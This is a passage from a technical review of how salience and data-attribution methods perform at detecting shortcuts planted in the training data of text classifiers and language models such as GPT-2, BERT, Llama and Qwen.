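When each name was in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 correctly classified only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews that contained the "positive" actor's name. At 0.1%, the "positive" name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points for two of the four pairs and by less than 1 point for the other two. Cate Blanchett's name lowered it by 5.5 points even at 0.01%, which is two or three reviews. GPT-2 may already have associated her name with praise, which could not happen with an invented word.

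Eshuijs and colleagues also made the cue less reliable. When each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and only 80% of those reviews had the expected label, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points. This is an average across pairs, and it may come mostly from one or two of them, since the pairs differed so much when the names were perfectly reliable.

A rare and imperfect cue can therefore mislead a model, but it is a poor ground truth. Bastings and colleagues could assume that the shortcut mattered in every input because their models followed it almost every time. GPT-2, however, classified 54% of the positive reviews correctly despite the "negative" actor. In those reviews, a faithful method might rank "wonderful" above the name, and precision at k would count that as an error. This is a good reason to compare the scores of planted names with those of random names instead, as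 Eshuijs and colleagues did.

### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues also looked at how GPT-2 processes the names. GPT-2 predicts the label at the last token, so attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, have to bring information about the name there. The researchers ran GPT-2 on a review with a planted name and again with a random name of the same length, then copied the internal values of one component at a time from the second run into the first. The label scores changed most when the copied values came from a few heads in the last layers. The most important of these heads attended more to planted names than to random ones.

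Their salience method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), is based on such heads. It measures how strongly each head's output favours one label over the other and keeps the set $H$ of heads above a threshold. The score of token $i$ is

$$HTA(x_i) = \sum_{(l,h)\in H} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot LD\!\left(x_i^{\,l-1}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\right)$$

Here $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention from the last position, $T$, to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ converts the token's vector at that layer into what the head would output if it attended only to that token, and $LD$ is the resulting difference between the logits of the two labels. For example, if a head's attention is 0.5 on a name and 0.1 on "dozed", and full attention would shift the difference by 4 for the name and 2 for "dozed", the name scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and "dozed" scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

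The researchers compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, using each review once with the "negative" actor's name and once with a random name. HTA and LIME had similar AUROCs, both higher than that of integrated gradients. HTA had a higher Cohen's d than LIME, which would give a developer more room for error in choosing a threshold. HTA also needs only one run of the model per review, while LIME needed 1,000 or 3,000 (the researchers give both figures).

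The comparison gives HTA an advantage, because its designers had already studied how GPT-2 processes these same names. But they also have evidence that doesn't depend on the comparison. When they switched off the selected heads, the average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than 1 point. Those heads were therefore responsible for most of the shortcut's effect.

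HTA may work less well on rarer cues. When the names were less frequent in training, more components helped process them, and the most important head no longer distinguished planted names from random ones.

HTA also tends to credit the token at which GPT-2 first has enough context to reach a conclusion. In "4/10", it scores "10" higher than "4" because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot interpret the "4" until it reaches the "10". If the planted shortcut is an ordered pair of tokens, HTA might mainly credit the second one. Its precision at 2 would then be about 0.5, even if it described the heads correctly.

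### The dispute over "dragon" and "lizard"

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, planted ordinary words in 30% of SST2's training examples, adding "dragon" to the positive ones and "lizard" to the negative ones. They trained BERT on the result and counted how often each explanation method ranked the planted word first. The gradient did so in 12.1% of examples and integrated gradients in 13.5%, compared with about 5% for a random ranking.

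Bastings and colleagues blame these low scores on averaging the entries of each gradient, but this is only part of the explanation, as discussed earlier. They did not test integrated gradients with averaging, so their results don't show how much averaging lowers its score.

The labels may be another cause. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose the planted word to match each review's existing label, so words like "delightful" also predicted the label. BERT could classify these reviews without "dragon", and a method that ranked "delightful" first might be right. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the labels of their synthetic examples at random. To measure how much BERT relied on the planted words, researchers could replace "dragon" with "lizard" in positive reviews and count how many predictions flip.

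Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran this test to support a different approach, training-feature attribution. It finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction and highlights words in them. One version retrieves the training examples that BERT represents as most and least similar to the input, then fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words. The word with the most weight was "dragon" or "lizard" 99% of the time.

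This version could score well even if BERT ignored both words. The training examples most similar to a positive review are mostly positive, and about 30% of positive examples contain "dragon", while no negative ones do. The simple classifier would therefore give "dragon" a large weight, which would be a false alarm if BERT ignored the word.

They also tested a natural shortcut, using 100 IMDB reviews that contain a rating. They first checked that BERT used the ratings. Removing the rating flipped 9% of predictions, and replacing a rating $r$ with $10 - r$ flipped 34%. A number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens in 64% of reviews with the gradient and 78% with integrated gradients. These figures are much higher than those for "dragon" and "lizard", but they count the top five tokens, not just the first, and the number may not be the rating.

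Finally, nine graduate students tried to find cues that the researchers had planted in the IMDB dataset: certain adjectives, first names or pronouns. For each type of cue, the students saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and could try their own inputs on the model.

| Explanation | Correct cue found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
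| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Students who saw only whole training examples mostly gave up early. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small and that its design somewhat favoured their method. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much any of the three helped. Still, the students knew they were looking for words correlated with the label, and most of those using integrated gradients failed to find them.

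### From planted tokens to real ratings

A developer can also look for patterns across a whole dataset instead of reading one explanation at a time. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova scored the tokens of each text with the L2 norm of BERT's gradient. They put each text's five highest scores in a vector with one entry per vocabulary token and set the other entries to zero. Then they grouped similar vectors with k-means clustering.

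They first tried this on SST2 with a planted token-in-context shortcut and partial-shortcut examples. They divided the test examples that BERT assigned to class 0 into three clusters. One cluster contained all 227 synthetic examples and nothing else.

They then looked for ratings in IMDB, where at least 12% of reviews contain one. Of 2,500 reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 had a rating. In one of the five clusters, the most salient tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Ratings appeared in 98% of the reviews in that cluster, but the cluster included only half of the 245 reviews with ratings.

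Most of the missing reviews had at most one digit among their top five tokens. Ebert and colleagues conclude that natural patterns are subtler than planted ones and do not determine the label. But it is unclear whether the L2 norm missed those ratings or BERT relied on other words. The second explanation is plausible because inverting the rating flipped only a third of the predictions in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test. However, they used a different BERT classifier.

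The planted shortcut was so easy to find that it couldn't distinguish good methods from bad ones. As a baseline, Ebert and colleagues clustered BERT's summary vector for each text, without using salience scores. This also isolated the planted examples perfectly. With the natural ratings, however, only 12% of the reviews in the baseline's best cluster contained a rating, compared with 9.8% of the whole sample.

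One result did carry over. Integrated gradients had done worse than the L2 norm on BERT with planted tokens, and it also did poorly when Ebert and colleagues used it to cluster the reviews with ratings.

They also checked some natural cues without planting anything. They listed the ten tokens with the highest average salience in Toxicity's abusive comments and inserted each one into harmless comments. This raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 41 percentage points on average. Inserting the words most strongly associated with the toxic label in the data raised it by 31 points, and inserting words from a published list of identity terms raised it by only 6. This check can confirm that the model is sensitive to the words a method finds, but not show which words the method missed.

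### Shortcuts without fixed tokens

The cues so far all consist of particular words. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) also planted cues that do not consist of particular words. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who tested image methods.) The table condenses their seven types of cue to five.

| Shortcut | Example of a cue for a high rating | Can precision at k score it? |
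|---|---|---|
| Single term | "honestly" | Yes |
| Synonyms | "honestly", "frankly speaking" or one of 13 others | Yes, with a k that varies |
| Category | The name of a country, not a city | Yes, if only the name counts |
| Concept | A passage about a beer's aroma | Only if the whole passage counts |
| Style | Formal wording instead of casual | No |

Even the single term was an imperfect cue to the label. In Yelp reviews, "honestly" was inserted into none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. If the ratings are equally common, only 40% of the reviews with "honestly" have five stars. Yet BERT's accuracy fell from 63% on a test set with the same pattern to 36% on one with the pattern reversed.

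They used SHAP to measure how much the planted words contributed to a five-star prediction. "Honestly" had an average score of 1.58, while other tokens averaged about zero. When they cut every insertion rate by a fifth, the score for "Honestly" fell to 0.53, and the score for the synonyms fell from 0.33 to 0.08. A slightly weaker or more varied cue can therefore have a much lower score, so a test with a perfect cue may make natural cues look easier to find than they are.

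For the category shortcut, the researchers added a sentence like "I wrote this review in Tokyo". The places in the test set were not in the training set, but reversing the pattern still lowered BERT's accuracy from 65% to 38%. BERT had evidently learned the categories, not just a list of names. A faithful method could highlight a different place in every review, and the developer would have to work out that countries and cities had opposite effects.

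Style has no specific tokens to use as ground truth. Zhou, Tang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reviews in formal or casual English, and reversing the style pattern lowered BERT's accuracy from 61% to 42%. Almost any word in a formal review may contribute to its style, so a faithful method might give each word only a little credit. The researchers applied SHAP only to the shortcuts made of particular words. For a concept, one could measure the share of salience that falls on the inserted passage, but this would not work for style.

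The same problem can occur with a natural shortcut. Models for natural language inference often predict entailment when every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise. "The banker is in a tall building" does not entail "The banker is tall", but a model may predict that it does. Every word of the hypothesis is part of the cue, so the developer would learn little from seeing them all highlighted.

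Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked at influential training examples instead and checked whether the top word in each appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis. With their best method it did in 81% of cases, compared with 17% for a random choice. A developer could notice this overlap because the other words in those examples do not overlap.

### Newer and larger models

Larger models also learn shortcuts. Zhou, Tang and colleagues repeated their tests on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their scores usually fell less than BERT's when the pattern was reversed, but not always. With formal and casual Yelp reviews, macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, fell by 0.25 for Llama 3 8B and by 0.22 for BERT. The researchers did not apply SHAP to the Llama models, so their study doesn't show whether salience methods would find the shortcuts in those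 models.

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tracks salience scores during the training of two small relatives of BERT. Dhayalkar planted a marker for the correct label at the start of 80% of the training examples, then measured the marker's share of total salience after each of five epochs, using the absolute value of gradient times input. This share peaked around the third epoch. The models' best accuracy on examples without markers was only 1 to 4 points lower than that of models trained without markers, so accuracy alone gave little sign of the shortcut.

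Dhayalkar also proposes a "stabilization point", the first epoch at which token rankings have stopped changing much. It was epoch 3 in every run, but the definition makes this almost inevitable. Five epochs give four changes in ranking, and the threshold is their median, the average of the middle two. The stabilization point is the first epoch at which the average of two successive changes is no higher than this threshold. If the changes shrink steadily, the middle two are those at epochs 3 and 4, so their average equals the threshold and the stabilization point is epoch 3. A longer training run would be a better test.

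In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the planted design to test methods for finding which training documents led a model to its answer. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Because the facts are invented, the model could have learned each one only from the documents that state it. If $N$ documents state a fact, a method's score is the fraction of its $N$ top-ranked documents that state the fact, which is precision at k with $k = N$.

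Yu and colleagues varied one property of the data at a time. The score of a method called TRAK fell from about 0.9 with one document per function to below 0.1 with 50. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions also lowered its score, to close to zero. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, did well throughout. It serves the same purpose here as ranking words by rarity does in the token test.

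They traced the failures to two causes. The methods average over all the tokens in a document, although only a few of them carry the fact. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts with a high probability $p$:

$$\nabla L_{CE} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{nlo}$$

Here $L_{nlo} = -\log[p/(1-p)]$ is the negative log-odds. At $p = 0.99$, the gradient of cross-entropy is a hundredth of the gradient of the negative log-odds. In one setting, switching to the negative log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised a simple method's score from 0.01 to 1.00.

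Yu and colleagues then checked whether these improvements carried over to an existing benchmark with real facts. They removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. The new loss increased the largest drop for TRAK from 8% to 40% and also helped the other two methods they tried. Counting only the top ten tokens had helped with the planted facts but didn't clearly help here, changing the results by at most six points in either direction.

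No published study appears to have tested precision at k with planted shortcuts on current large language models. Recent evaluations of salience methods on these models mostly use deletion tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) removes or neutralises the top-ranked tokens in prompts to six models and measures how much less likely a fixed response becomes.

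*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that in some of these tests, the amount of text kept depends on a method's average score, so a method can look more faithful simply because more of the input is kept. The paper proposes keeping the same share of the input for every method. This makes the comparison fairer, but nobody knows which tokens the model used.

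The closest planted test is Lee and colleagues' "Bumfuzzle" experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, but it measured the share of importance on the trigger, not precision at k. The advice to use the L2 norm is therefore still based on results from BERT. Gradient times input did better than the L2 norm on the LSTM but worse on BERT, so the order could easily change again on a Llama or Qwen model. Yu and colleagues have already planted facts in a model with 4 billion parameters, so planting a two-token shortcut in a model of that size should be feasible.
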